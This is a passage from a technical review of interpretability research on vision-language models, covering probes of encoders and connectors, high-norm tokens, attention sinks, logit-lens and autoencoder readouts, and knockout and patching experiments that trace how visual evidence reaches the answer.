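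Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the hand-off between vision and language. Their probes support this only if "hand-off" is understood broadly. The encoder probes take every image patch as input, about two million numbers for Llama, while the language-model probes take only the tokens of the text prompt. The team did not probe the connector's output separately, so LLaVA-OneVision's drop could come from the connector or from attention that fails to carry positions from the image tokens to the text.

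Their fine-tuning results count against their suggestion that the failures reflect fundamental constraints of the architecture, at least for positions. After training on 100,000 examples, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on position questions rose from 42% to 88%, and Llama's from 64% to 92%. The same architectures could evidently carry most position information when trained to do so. LLaVA-OneVision still answered only 36% of distance questions correctly after fine-tuning. Two newer commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered almost every position question correctly without fine-tuning.

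### Matching colours to shapes

To find a red square in a crowded plot, a model needs vectors that connect the colour with the shape. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) argue that the encoder often fails to make this connection. They studied CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In one example, they gave it a picture of a red square and a green circle, and the text "a green square". A heat map of the areas that contributed to the match highlighted both objects, although neither is a green square.

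To find a cause, they drew 500 simple images, each with one to five objects, and recorded the activations of 24,576 neurons in the encoder's MLP layers. For each neuron, they took the 30 images that activated it most and counted how often each of 16 features (shapes, colours and positions) appeared. They computed the entropy of these counts, which is low when a few features dominate. Some low-entropy neurons still responded to several features, which researchers call superposition. For example, one neuron in layer 16 was most active for circles, squares and pink objects.

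The team also reports that pairs of features with more superposition lay closer together in the encoder's summary of the image, and that a simple classifier confused them more often. They describe the correlation as weak. There is also a problem with how they measure superposition. If aᵢ(f) is neuron i's share of responses to feature f, their score for two features is

S(f₁, f₂) = Σᵢ [aᵢ(f₁) + aᵢ(f₂)]

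Suppose one neuron responds only to red and another only to squares. The score is 1 + 1 = 2. If both neurons instead respond equally to red and squares, they mix the features, but the score is still 2. The score reflects the neurons' total response to the two features, but not whether the same neurons respond to both.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues did not alter any neurons or test a complete VLM. A VLM may not make the same mistakes as CLIP, because matching an image to a caption depends on CLIP's text encoder as well as its vision encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP was much worse at identifying parts of animals, such as a cat's ear, than LLaVA-1.5-13B, which reads vectors from the same vision encoder. The vectors must therefore have contained information that CLIP's text encoder could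 not use.

### High-norm tokens and registers

Some patch vectors stop describing their own patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that a few vectors in large vision encoders have a norm, or length, about ten times that of the others. In the largest version of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels, these made up about 2.4% of the patch vectors. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, mostly in background areas where a patch closely resembled its neighbours.

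Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to find out what these vectors store. The probes identified a patch's position in the image 42% of the time from an ordinary vector and 23% of the time from a high-norm one. Reconstructing the patch's pixels also worked less well from high-norm vectors. But the probes recognised the type of aircraft in a photograph 79% of the time from a single high-norm vector, compared with 17% from an ordinary one. For bird species, the figures were 85% and 19%. The team infers that the encoder reuses patches with little local information to store information about the whole image.

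High-norm vectors make attention maps harder to interpret. They draw a lot of attention, so a map for the banana question may be brightest on a bare wall. A researcher could conclude that the model relies on the wall, when the vector at that position mostly describes the whole scene.

Registers give the encoder another place to keep this information. They are extra input vectors that correspond to no patch. Their starting values are learned in training, and the encoder discards them at its output. When Darcet and colleagues trained encoders with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared. With DINOv2, a method that finds objects from the encoder's features then located them in 55% of the images in one dataset, up from 35%. With OpenCLIP, a reproduction of CLIP, the method did slightly worse with registers. The team used four registers, and *ViT-5* (2026), a redesign of the vision transformer,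 includes four by default.

Registers can also be added to an encoder that is already trained. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms in an OpenCLIP encoder to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. They appended an empty token, copied each neuron's highest activation to it and set the neuron to zero on all other tokens. The high norm moved to the added token. Switching the neurons off without copying their activations to an added token reduced image classification accuracy by about 20%, so the encoder seems to need the stored information somewhere.

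Doing the same in the vision encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B made the language model's attention maps cleaner, but the VLM's average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2%, and no single score changed by more than 0.8 points. In this model, the high-norm tokens seem to mislead people who read attention maps more than they harm the answers.

High norms can still destroy visual evidence if they occur on a patch that contains it. CLIP sometimes misclassifies an object because it has a misleading word written on it. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches that contained the word, the share of images misclassified this way fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the word in the image itself had nearly the same effect, reducing the share to 7.6%.

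Removing high norms does not necessarily return information to the object's own patches. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found the patch whose vector was most similar to the encoder's summary of the image. This patch was inside the main object's bounding box in 42.7% of images for an ordinary vision transformer and 41.5% for one with registers. For OpenCLIP, the figures were 39.8% without registers and 37.6% with them. A convolutional network, where each layer passes information only between nearby areas, reached 68.4%.

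Shi and colleagues explain this as a shortcut. The training labels describe only the whole image, most patches are background, and attention lets any patch receive information about the object. When they confined attention to small windows in every layer, the share of images with the top patch inside the box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Their measure shows that background patches resemble the summary, which fits the spread of information in the scatter-plot experiment. The object's patches may still hold their own content, since a patch can describe a banana's colour without resembling a summary of the scene. It is therefore safer to probe the object's patches and the background separately, and to check both for high norms.

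### What changes in the connector

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured how the connectors of three VLMs change the encoder's vectors, without choosing a property such as colour in advance. One of their measures compares neighbours. For each image x, they found the k images with the most similar vectors before the connector and again after it, and calculated the share that appeared in both lists:

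R(x, k) = |N_before(x, k) ∩ N_after(x, k)| / k

They also trained a network f to reconstruct the encoder's vector v for every patch p from the connector's output C(v). The loss for a patch is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

loss(p) = ‖vₚ − f(C(v))ₚ‖²

The table's neighbour results come from photographs of birds, and its reconstruction results come from everyday scenes. "Same species found" is how often a bird photograph's five nearest photographs included one of the same species.

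| Model and connector | Numbers per image, before → after | Neighbours kept (k = 100) | Same species found, before → after | Average reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, two-layer MLP | 590,000 → 2,359,000 | 40% | 21.8% → 17.2% | 0.09 |
| Idefics2, attention-based compression | 664,000 → 262,000 | 39% | 30.8% → 25.3% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, merging of four patches | 737,000 → 516,000 | 8% | 11.7% → 26.4% | 1.07 |

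Qwen2.5-VL's connector changed the nearest neighbours most, yet searching for birds worked more than twice as well after the connector than before it. A change of neighbours is therefore poor evidence of lost information. Li and colleagues suggest that this model's encoder, which was trained further with the rest of the model, relies on the connector to make its output more meaningful. For LLaVA, the search got worse by about a fifth according to these figures, although the paper's text says 41.4%.

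LLaVA's connector also kept only 40% of the neighbours, but the network could reconstruct the encoder's vectors with little error. The connector apparently kept most of the information but arranged it differently.

The reconstruction losses for the other two models are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues used a small MLP for LLaVA and a much larger transformer for Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA's connector, the loss on one dataset rose from 0.05 to 0.24, so the choice of network alone can make a connector look worse. They also rescaled the vectors by their mean and standard deviation. If the reported loss is an average over a vector's entries, as its size suggests, always guessing the mean would give a loss of about 1. The network for Qwen2.5-VL would then have learnt almost nothing, and we could infer little about the connector from its loss.

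Li and colleagues' evidence only weakly supports their claim that high reconstruction loss reliably predicts where models struggle. Images with higher loss tended to get worse captions, but the rank correlations were only about −0.1 for LLaVA and −0.2 for Idefics2, and close to zero for Qwen2.5-VL. They also used questions about photographs taken by blind people, with the region containing the answer marked by annotators in each photograph. For LLaVA, higher loss inside that region went with lower accuracy, while higher loss outside it went with higher accuracy. For Idefics2, higher loss anywhere in the image went with lower accuracy, and for Qwen2.5-VL there was no clear relation.

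We would expect the LLaVA result if the connector had damaged the relevant evidence. In one example, someone asked for the fifth number in a photograph and LLaVA answered "18". The correct digit was an 8, and its patches were among the ten with the highest loss. But a blurred or unusual digit might be hard both to reconstruct and to read, even with a perfect connector. Li and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the loss comes from the connector or from limits of the reconstruction network. Probing for the digit before and after the connector would give a more direct answer.

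### What the backbone can make up for

Even if the encoder's vectors are poor, the backbone may be able to improve them. Takishita and colleagues tested this with 2,840 parts of animals and people in photographs. A patch of fur is hard to identify as a tail without seeing the rest of the cat, so identifying parts depends on information from other patches.

They applied the logit lens to the image tokens on each part and looked up the rank of the right word, such as "tail", among all the words in the vocabulary V:

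score = 1 − log(rank) / log|V|

Each part's score is the highest score from any of its tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the right word scores 1 if it ranks first and 0.8 if it ranks eighth. The models averaged about 0.8 or more, so the right word usually ranked near the top.

The team then used attention knockout to stop the part's patches from attending to the rest of the image. Applying knockout only in the backbone of LLaVA-1.5-13B hardly lowered the score, because the encoder had already supplied the context. Applying it in both the encoder and the backbone lowered the score sharply. Most of that drop disappeared when the team applied it only in the encoder, so the backbone had rebuilt much of the missing context from other image tokens despite its causal mask.

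How much the backbone could rebuild depended on where Takishita and colleagues blocked attention in the encoder. In the 13-billion-parameter model, blocking it in the last six of 24 layers had almost no effect, but blocking it in the last 18 was nearly as harmful as blocking it in all 24. They conclude that the first six layers build something the backbone cannot replace. Their comparison seems to point to the middle layers instead, since leaving attention intact in only the first six made almost no difference. The two models with seven-billion-parameter backbones recovered less, even when attention was blocked in only the last six layers.

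These results make it risky to blame the encoder for a wrong answer just because a probe performs poorly on its vectors. Their scope is narrow, though, because the score measures how easily the logit lens can read a word from an image token, not whether the model answers a question correctly. The animals and people were easy to see, since each filled at least a fifth of the image, and the knockout removed context but left the part's own pixels in place.

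The backbone can't rebuild details that never reached the encoder. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks a photograph 4,032 pixels wide to 336 pixels, a twelfth of its width. A letter 24 pixels tall in that photograph becomes two pixels tall, which is too small to tell most letters apart.

An experimenter can test for this by cropping the area around the letter from the original photograph, enlarging it and asking the question again. A correct answer suggests that resolution was the problem, although the crop also removes other objects that may have distracted the model. If the answer is still wrong but a probe can read the letter from the encoder's output, the failure probably occurs after the encoder. A later section compares such readouts with the model's full answers.

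## Reading the image tokens inside the language model

Once the image tokens enter the language model, researchers can study which ones it needs and at what depth their vectors begin to resemble word vectors.

### Removing an object's tokens

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) asked whether LLaVA-1.5-7B recognises an object from the tokens at its location or from the high-norm background tokens that hold information about the whole scene. They collected 4,318 photographs in which an object covered about 2–4% of the image. To include a photograph, they required the model to name the object in the original and miss it once noise covered those pixels, which excluded objects the model could guess from the surroundings.

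The team replaced chosen tokens at the backbone's input with an average image token computed from 50,000 other photographs. They then asked the model for a description, asked it whether the object was present, and gave it about 100 handwritten questions such as "What is on the bed?" The table shows how many correct answers became wrong.

| Tokens replaced (average number) | Description | Object present? | Handwritten questions |
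|---|---|---|---|
| Object (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| High-norm tokens (3.1) | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Highest gradient scores (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random tokens (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |

The gradient scores estimate how strongly each token supports the answer "Yes" when the model is asked whether the object is present. Replacing 33 tokens on and around the object did more damage than replacing the 40 tokens with the highest scores, so much of the information about an object is in tokens on or near it. Some of it is outside the object's own tokens, since replacing those alone spoiled only a third of the descriptions.

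Replacing the high-norm tokens changed few answers, but each image had only about three such tokens. The first two columns of results may also be based on a small sample. Except for the random-token results, every percentage the paper reports for these two tests is a multiple of 1/39, which suggests about 40 photographs instead of thousands. In the same experiment on LLaVA-Phi, a related model with a different backbone, replacing the object tokens and those next to them spoiled between 83% and 96% of the answers, which supports the main result.

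### Words at image positions

Neo and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the image tokens of 170 photographs with larger objects. In the layer that worked best for each photograph, the top word was the object's category name at an average of 23.7% of the object's positions. That layer was usually late, around layer 26 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the average was only 6.5%, again in the late layers.

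Picking the best layer for each photograph raises these figures, but counting only the category's name as correct lowers them. For example, a patch on a patterned sweater gave "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", which describes the patch well but doesn't name the garment. Takishita and colleagues scored more leniently, which partly explains why their logit-lens results for animal parts were much higher.

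Some of the words had no apparent influence on the model's output. In a photograph of apples, background tokens gave numbers that might have been counts of the fruit. When the team replaced those tokens, the model's description didn't change, and the numbers still appeared at the same positions. Neo and colleagues suspect that the backbone produces them as a by-product. (They also blocked attention from the image tokens, an approach that the next section covers.)

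The logit lens may find so little in early layers because the unembedding matrix suits only late vectors. Alternatively, early image tokens may not resemble the vectors that the backbone produces for text at the same depth. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility with sparse autoencoders in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*.

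A sparse autoencoder decomposes a vector x into a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU sets negative entries to zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in many features at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as yellow objects. Researchers describe a feature by examining the inputs that activate it most.

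Venhoff and colleagues joined CLIP to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model, and trained only a linear connector between them. Because Gemma's weights did not change, they could use autoencoders that others had already trained on the text-only model, one for each layer. If an image token resembles text at a given layer, that layer's autoencoder should reconstruct it accurately with few active features.

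In the early layers, the autoencoders reconstructed image tokens poorly and needed many features. With depth, reconstruction improved and the number of features fell, and both levelled off around layer 18 of 26. The team also gave GPT-4o the descriptions of the three strongest features for each of 1,000 images, after discarding features that were active too often. The share of images with a matching description rose steeply and levelled off at about the same depth.

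At least in this model, then, the logit lens fails at early layers both because of the unembedding matrix and because early image tokens look unlike the text vectors at their own depth. Any visual evidence behind a "banana" feature at layer 18 must already have been present in the image tokens at the input in some form, so these failures don't mean that the evidence arrives late.

Other VLMs may follow a different schedule, since most developers also train the backbone on images. The frozen model also scored lower than LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA, a test of questions about photographs (39.6% against 62.0%).

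### Comparing image tokens with words in context

The logit lens and a layer's autoencoder both compare an image token with a fixed standard. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compares it with text vectors from eight layers of a language model. These are the vectors of the words in about three million short descriptions of image regions, which were run through the model. For each image token, the method retrieves the five vectors, from any of these layers, with the highest cosine similarity, which compares direction and ignores length. A token on a clock tower might match the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

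GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the image. Across 15 VLMs and all the layers tested, it accepted 68% of image tokens with LatentLens, 32% when the tokens were compared with the backbone's input word embeddings, and 24% with the logit lens. In nine models for which the team trained only the connector, the logit lens scored below 25% in early layers, while LatentLens mostly stayed between 60% and 85% at every depth.

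The difference arises partly because the logit lens decodes every vector as a prediction of the next word. For example, on an image token that covered the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" but the logit lens returned "potato".

LatentLens also suggests why Venhoff and colleagues saw a mismatch. Image tokens at the backbone's input were often closest to text vectors from layer 8 or 16, and they matched text vectors from their own layer only deeper in the model. An autoencoder trained on layer-2 text would probably reconstruct such a token badly, even if the token were easy to interpret using layer-8 text.

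With a frozen backbone, the image tokens changed little in the early layers. Their cosine similarity to their input vectors often stayed above 0.8 until the middle of the model, whereas for text tokens it was often below 0.4 by layer 4. Some of the apparent progress from meaningless vectors to words is therefore an artifact of the logit lens. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the backbone on images, the similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.10 by the end of the model.

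These results overturn the general claim that early image tokens are uninterpretable, but the 68% figure needs qualification. The judge accepted words that described something elsewhere in the picture or were only abstractly related to it, and these made up about a third of the interpretations. It accepted 12% of tokens even when the connector had trained for only 100 steps. LatentLens's results also varied by model, with 55–62% of tokens interpretable in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B but only 33–35% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

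Much of the image tokens' resemblance to words also seems to come from training on language. When Krojer and colleagues trained a connector only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image, the share of interpretable tokens fell from 72% to 38%, and most of the remaining matches were generic words such as "upper" and "background". A token that resembles no word may therefore still carry visual evidence. The team did not test whether the retrieved words affect a VLM's answers.

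### What attention can retrieve

Text positions get visual evidence through the image tokens' keys and values, which the model stores in the key-value cache. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) examined these vectors in LLaVA-OneVision 7B and two other VLMs.

They used the values for six tasks, such as outlining objects and matching points between two photographs of similar objects. For each task, they chose the best result from all heads and layers, which gives the values an advantage over the connector's single set of vectors. The best values did better than the connector's output on all six tasks. Point-matching accuracy, for example, was 46.1% for the best values and 36.9% for the connector's output. The best values still did worse on three of the six tasks than SigLIP, the original vision encoder before its multimodal training.

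The values outlined objects best at layers 14–15, and their performance then fell steeply. Neo and colleagues found that object names become easiest to read around layer 26 of LLaVA-1.5. The two findings are compatible because they come from different models, and because a vector can move closer to the word "banana" while losing the detail needed to trace the banana's edge.

Text placed before an image can alter the image tokens' values. One test used these values to label regions of photographs of highways at night. Beginning the prompt with a correct statement of the place and time raised the score from 63.4 to 68.2, while a false statement lowered it to 62.1. Probes of image tokens should therefore use the same preceding text throughout.

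The team also looked for evidence that was present in the values but not reflected in the model's answer. In 234 questions, the model had to say which of two pictures shared the art style of a third. It was right 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. Averaging each picture's values and choosing the picture whose average was closer to the third's would have been right about 81% of the time. On 33.3% of all the questions, comparing the values gave the right answer and the model gave the wrong one. The reverse happened on 6.0%.

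This gap shows that useful information about style was available to attention, but it doesn't explain why the model failed to use it. The researchers' method compares the pictures by design, whereas the model has to infer from the question that it should compare them, and on what basis. The gap was much smaller on point matching, where only the values gave the right answer on 7.5% of questions and only the model did on 2.5%.

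### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of the question. Text-only models also have them, often at the start of the prompt. When no earlier token is relevant, a sink whose value vector is close to zero can take up the attention while adding little to the output.

Some image-token sinks begin in the vision encoder. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found three to five tokens per image in LLaVA-1.5-7B whose encoder vectors had norms above 100, while most were below 60. Each received about seven times as much attention in the backbone as an ordinary image token. Other image tokens became sinks only inside the backbone, and their unusually large values were in different vector entries than in the first group.

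To find out what the encoder's sinks contain, the team passed the image tokens through the backbone while blocking other tokens from attending to them, then decoded the final vectors into words. Across 300 photographs of cats and 300 of people, the sinks tended to decode to words for the main object, while ordinary tokens produced far fewer relevant words. But many ordinary tokens lie on the background, so comparing the sinks with ordinary tokens on the object would have been a stricter test.

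The team then tested the model with only these sinks as visual input, and with only the other image tokens. The sinks alone worked well when the image was simple and the question could be answered from the whole scene. For questions about details in complex images, the model did better with only the other tokens. These results suggest that sinks from the encoder can supply a rough summary of the image, but they don't show that the model relies on that summary when all the other tokens are available. Neo and colleagues found that removing high-norm tokens had only a small effect, which suggests that the model may not need the summary to recognise objects.

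*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten newer models and reached a more sceptical conclusion. It defined a sink as an image token outside the queried object that gets at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention on the image were spread evenly across its tokens. In seven of the models, sinks received between 24% and 81% of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest. The share was 2% in InternVL3-8B and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which have the same vision encoder, so the language backbone strongly influences whether sinks form.

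The sinks had keys that pointed in the same direction as the key of the main text sink. To measure this, the team subtracted the mean image key k̄ from both keys and took the cosine:

c(j) = cos(kⱼ − k̄, k_text sink − k̄)

In all seven models, this score ranked a random sink above a random non-sink image token at least 99% of the time. Ranking tokens by the norm of their vectors, a common way to find sinks, did so only 25% of the time in one model, worse than chance.

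The team then edited the sinks' keys, but not their values, to remove their unusual alignment with the text sink. In the four models with sinks whose text positions can attend to the whole prompt, most of the freed attention went to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended image token was never on the queried object before the edit and was on it in 47% of images afterwards, but 99% of the answers stayed the same. As with the registers that Jiang and colleagues added, the attention maps became cleaner but the answers did not improve.

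Gemma-4 is an exception. In most of its layers, each token can attend only to a limited stretch of preceding text and image tokens, so question tokens often can't attend to the text sink. Some image tokens act as sinks instead. Their value vectors are of ordinary size, and they dominate the attention output in those layers. A sink's contribution therefore depends on its values as well as its attention weight.

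The two papers identify sinks differently and test different models, so both may be right. The encoder's high-norm tokens can hold a summary of the scene in LLaVA-1.5 while the sinks in Qwen3-VL pass on almost no information.

Another experiment suggests that some heavily reused image tokens hurt performance. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* identified image keys that hardly varied across 1,000 photographs. Blocking text from attending to them in the last ten layers of LLaVA-OneVision raised its score on POPE, the object-presence test, from 78.1 to 81.2, while blocking them in early layers reduced performance. The paper takes this as proof that the late keys lead to artifacts, but blocking any tokens also shifts attention to the remaining ones, which could account for some of the gain.

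### Following the work of the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder decomposes the state of a vector at one point. It doesn't show what the next MLP layer does with that state. A transcoder has the same form but a different target, since it takes the MLP's input x and learns to predict its output:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

W_d f + b_d ≈ MLP(x)

If a banana patch activates a "yellow fruit" feature in the transcoder, the feature's direction in W_d approximates what the MLP adds to the residual stream in response.

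In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder for every layer of Gemma 3-4B-IT. Each has 40,960 features, and only the 64 strongest can be active at once. They trained the transcoders on 200 million tokens of text, then on 300 million tokens of images with captions or questions. The transcoders left 4.9% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, about the same as autoencoders trained to reconstruct those outputs (4.8%).

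To attribute a word to image patches, the team added up the contributions of features across layers:

S = Σ fᵢ (dᵢ · ∇ₕz)

Here z is the word's logit, h is the MLP's output, fᵢ is a feature's activation and dᵢ is its direction. The gradient ∇ₕz estimates how much a small change in h would alter the logit. If a feature on a banana patch has an activation of 3, and moving h one unit along the feature's direction would raise the logit of "yellow" by 0.2, the feature contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A patch's score is the sum of these contributions across its features and layers.

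The team checked these scores on captions by removing the ten highest-scoring patches and measuring the drop in the word's probability. In the examples they present, patches chosen with transcoders matched the word better than those chosen with autoencoders, and removing them had a larger effect. The paper gives no average over a test set, so it's unclear how often this holds.

A second check paired an unrelated photograph with questions that don't need an image, such as "What is 20 + 30?". Removing the highest-scoring patches had almost no effect on the answer. But removing any other patches would presumably have had no effect either, so this result is weak evidence about the scores. The traced connections are more informative, because they showed few links between the photograph and the answer.

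Damianos and colleagues also asked whether these traces differ when the model hallucinates. They compared 100 answers that GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated with 50 it had labelled as correct. Paths in the hallucinated cases covered slightly shorter distances in the token sequence (64.5 positions on average, against 69.6) and relied a little more on a single dominant feature. A simple classifier using five such measures reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it would rank a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Distances in the sequence also depend on the length of the question and answer, which might explain part of the signal.

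Individual features were hard to interpret. Only four of the 40,960 features per layer responded to a single word or word fragment, and about half responded to between 21 and 100. The team takes this to mean that the features lack single meanings. This measure is strict, because a feature with one meaning, such as yellow things, should still respond to "banana", "lemon" and many other words. A later section discusses attempts to change answers by altering autoencoder features.

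Even an accurate transcoder covers only the MLP's computation and leaves out the attention that carries the colour from a banana token to the last token.

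## Tracing the route from the image tokens to the answer

Attention can carry the colour of a banana to the last token by two routes. In the direct pathway, the colour moves straight from the image tokens that cover the banana to the last token. In the text-mediated pathway, it moves first from those image tokens to the tokens of the question "What colour is the banana?", and then from the question tokens to the last token. Early studies used attention knockout to find out which route VLMs take, but reached different conclusions.

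### Blocking one route at a time

Neo and colleagues, who removed object tokens from LLaVA-1.5, also blocked attention. According to Salazar and colleagues' summary, performance dropped when the last token could not attend to the image, which suggests that this token gets object information directly from the image.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested four LLaVA models on six types of question from GQA, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", and used only questions that the model answered correctly. They blocked a route in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the probability p of the original answer changed:

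change = 100% × (p blocked − p original) / p original

In LLaVA-1.5-13B, stopping the question's tokens from attending to the image in the first few layers lowered the answer's probability by about 60% on average. Doing the same around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% in four of the six question types. In the middle layers, stopping the last token from attending to the question lowered the probability by up to 30%. Stopping the last token from attending to the image had little effect, apart from a slight drop on open questions such as "In which part of the image is the dog?"

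Zhang and colleagues infer that the question's tokens take in the whole image in the lowest layers and the relevant objects a little later, before passing the result to the last token. They tested this by separately blocking the image tokens on the objects that the question mentions and the remaining image tokens. Blocking the remaining tokens caused most of the early drop, and blocking the object tokens caused most of the later one. But the remaining tokens often far outnumber the object tokens, so blocking them also redistributes more attention, which might account for part of the early drop. The small effect of blocking the direct pathway is also inconclusive, because the last token could still read the image in the 31 of the model's 40 layers that remained open.

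A much larger model seems to need both routes when it describes a picture. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for 80 photographs. They used a language model to compare the objects in each description before and after a knockout, and calculated

F1 = 2 × shared / (2 × shared + missing + added)

where "shared" counts objects in both descriptions, "missing" those only in the original and "added" those only in the new one. Because the language model matched objects inconsistently, F1 was only about 0.8 even when a knockout changed almost nothing.

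When the words of the description could not attend to the image, F1 fell to 0.4. For example, the model still mentioned a black cat in a white sink but left out the faucet and the toothpaste. When the request's tokens could not attend to the image, F1 was zero, and the model replied that it could not describe images. Kaduri and colleagues conclude that the request's tokens hold a summary of the scene, while the model reads finer details from the image tokens as it writes.

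In another test, they kept only the vectors of the request, "describe the image", and had the model answer new yes-or-no questions from them. It was right on 73.5% of questions about the type of scene, but only 46.7% of those about colours or counts, where guessing would give 50%. The model had computed these vectors before it received the questions, and the request didn't ask about any particular colour. The tokens of a specific question, such as "What colour is the banana?", might well hold more about the banana.

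In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) studied questions that require both the image and a remembered fact. One example pairs an image of the Space Needle with the question "Which city is this building located in?" The team replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal" and then copied internal vectors from the original run into the altered run. In LLaVA-7B, copying the outputs of MLP layers 1 to 4 at the replaced words did the most to restore the answer "Seattle". In a text-only model with the same language backbone, the corresponding layers were 4 to 7.

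Both runs used the same photograph, so this experiment shows where the model processes the words "this building" and retrieves facts about what they refer to. It doesn't trace the visual evidence. To do that, Basu and colleagues calculated how much each token j contributes to token i through attention:

aᵢⱼ = Σₕ Aᵢⱼ (xⱼ W_V) W_O

In the sum over heads h, Aᵢⱼ is a head's attention weight, and W_V and W_O are the matrices that produce its values and output. The largest contributions to the words "this building" came in the first attention layer, from roughly the last 36 of the 576 image tokens. Layers 16 and 17 then contributed most to the transfer from those words to the last token.

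These measurements fit text mediation, but the team did not block or patch the route. Basu and colleagues suggest that the last 36 image tokens may summarise the picture. In LLaVA's 24 by 24 grid, those tokens cover the bottom row and half of the row above, whatever the picture shows. They are also the image tokens nearest to the question in the sequence, so their position might explain their large contributions better than their content does.

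*Causal tracing* on the last token alone can't establish the route from the image tokens to the answer. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that the last token's attention has a strong causal effect in the intermediate layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. The output of that attention mixes information from the image and the question, so an experimenter has to change the two separately.

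### Giving the two routes different evidence

Salazar and colleagues traced this route with activation patching. For a pair of images, one of a circle and one of a square, they ran the model on the circle but replaced the question tokens' vectors in every layer with those from the run on the square. The image tokens then carried evidence for "circle", while the question tokens carried whatever information about the square had reached them. The model's answer shows which of the two had more influence on it.

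The three tasks for Qwen3-VL-4B were naming an object (recognition), saying where it is relative to another object (relations) and saying where it is in the image (localization). In recognition, the model's answers followed the patched question in 0% of cases with drawn shapes and 3.3% with photographs. In relations, they followed it in 98% and 91.4% of cases. In localization, the rate depended on the type of image, at 0% for shapes and 89.9% for photographs.

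Patching one layer at a time showed at which layers the evidence moves. In relation tasks, replacing the image tokens' vectors changed the answer in early layers but not in later ones. By then, the question's tokens carried the evidence, and the last token read it from them. In recognition tasks, replacing the image tokens' vectors changed the answer until late in the network, while replacing the question tokens' vectors never did.

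Salazar and colleagues suggest that, in photographs, localization depends on the question's tokens because the model first has to find the right object among others. They did not test this by adding distractors to the drawings. The photographs also differed from the drawings in other ways. Mirroring limited the photograph pairs to left and right, while the drawings used four positions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, localization depended on the question's tokens even with drawn shapes.

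Listing the permitted answers in the prompt can also change the route. When the recognition prompt included "Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle", patching the question's tokens in the middle layers often changed the answer. Listing the answers did not change the route for relations or localization, and rewording the question without listing them did not change it in any task. The model may collect evidence for an answer at the listed word, such as "circle", but Salazar and colleagues did not patch the listed words separately.

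This helps explain the earlier disagreement, and both teams could be right about the questions they used. Neo and colleagues mostly asked open questions such as "What is the person holding?", which resemble recognition tasks. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types name the possible answers, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?", and others ask about positions or comparisons.

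The results also held in larger models. In Qwen3-VL-32B, answers followed the patched question for 99.1% of relation questions about photographs and for none of the recognition questions. However, the recognition result for photographs rests on only 61 pairs for the 4-billion-parameter model and 56 for the largest. InternVL3.5-4B showed the same pattern as Qwen3-VL-4B, but patching the question's tokens shifted its answers somewhat less.

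When two sources conflict, the answer shows which one is stronger, but the weaker one may still contribute. If the image tokens supplied 70% of the support for an answer and the question's tokens 30%, the answer could still follow the image every time. The layer-by-layer scores make a large contribution from the weaker source unlikely in recognition, but they are based on probabilities, which can hide small effects.

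### Why blocking a route in use may change nothing

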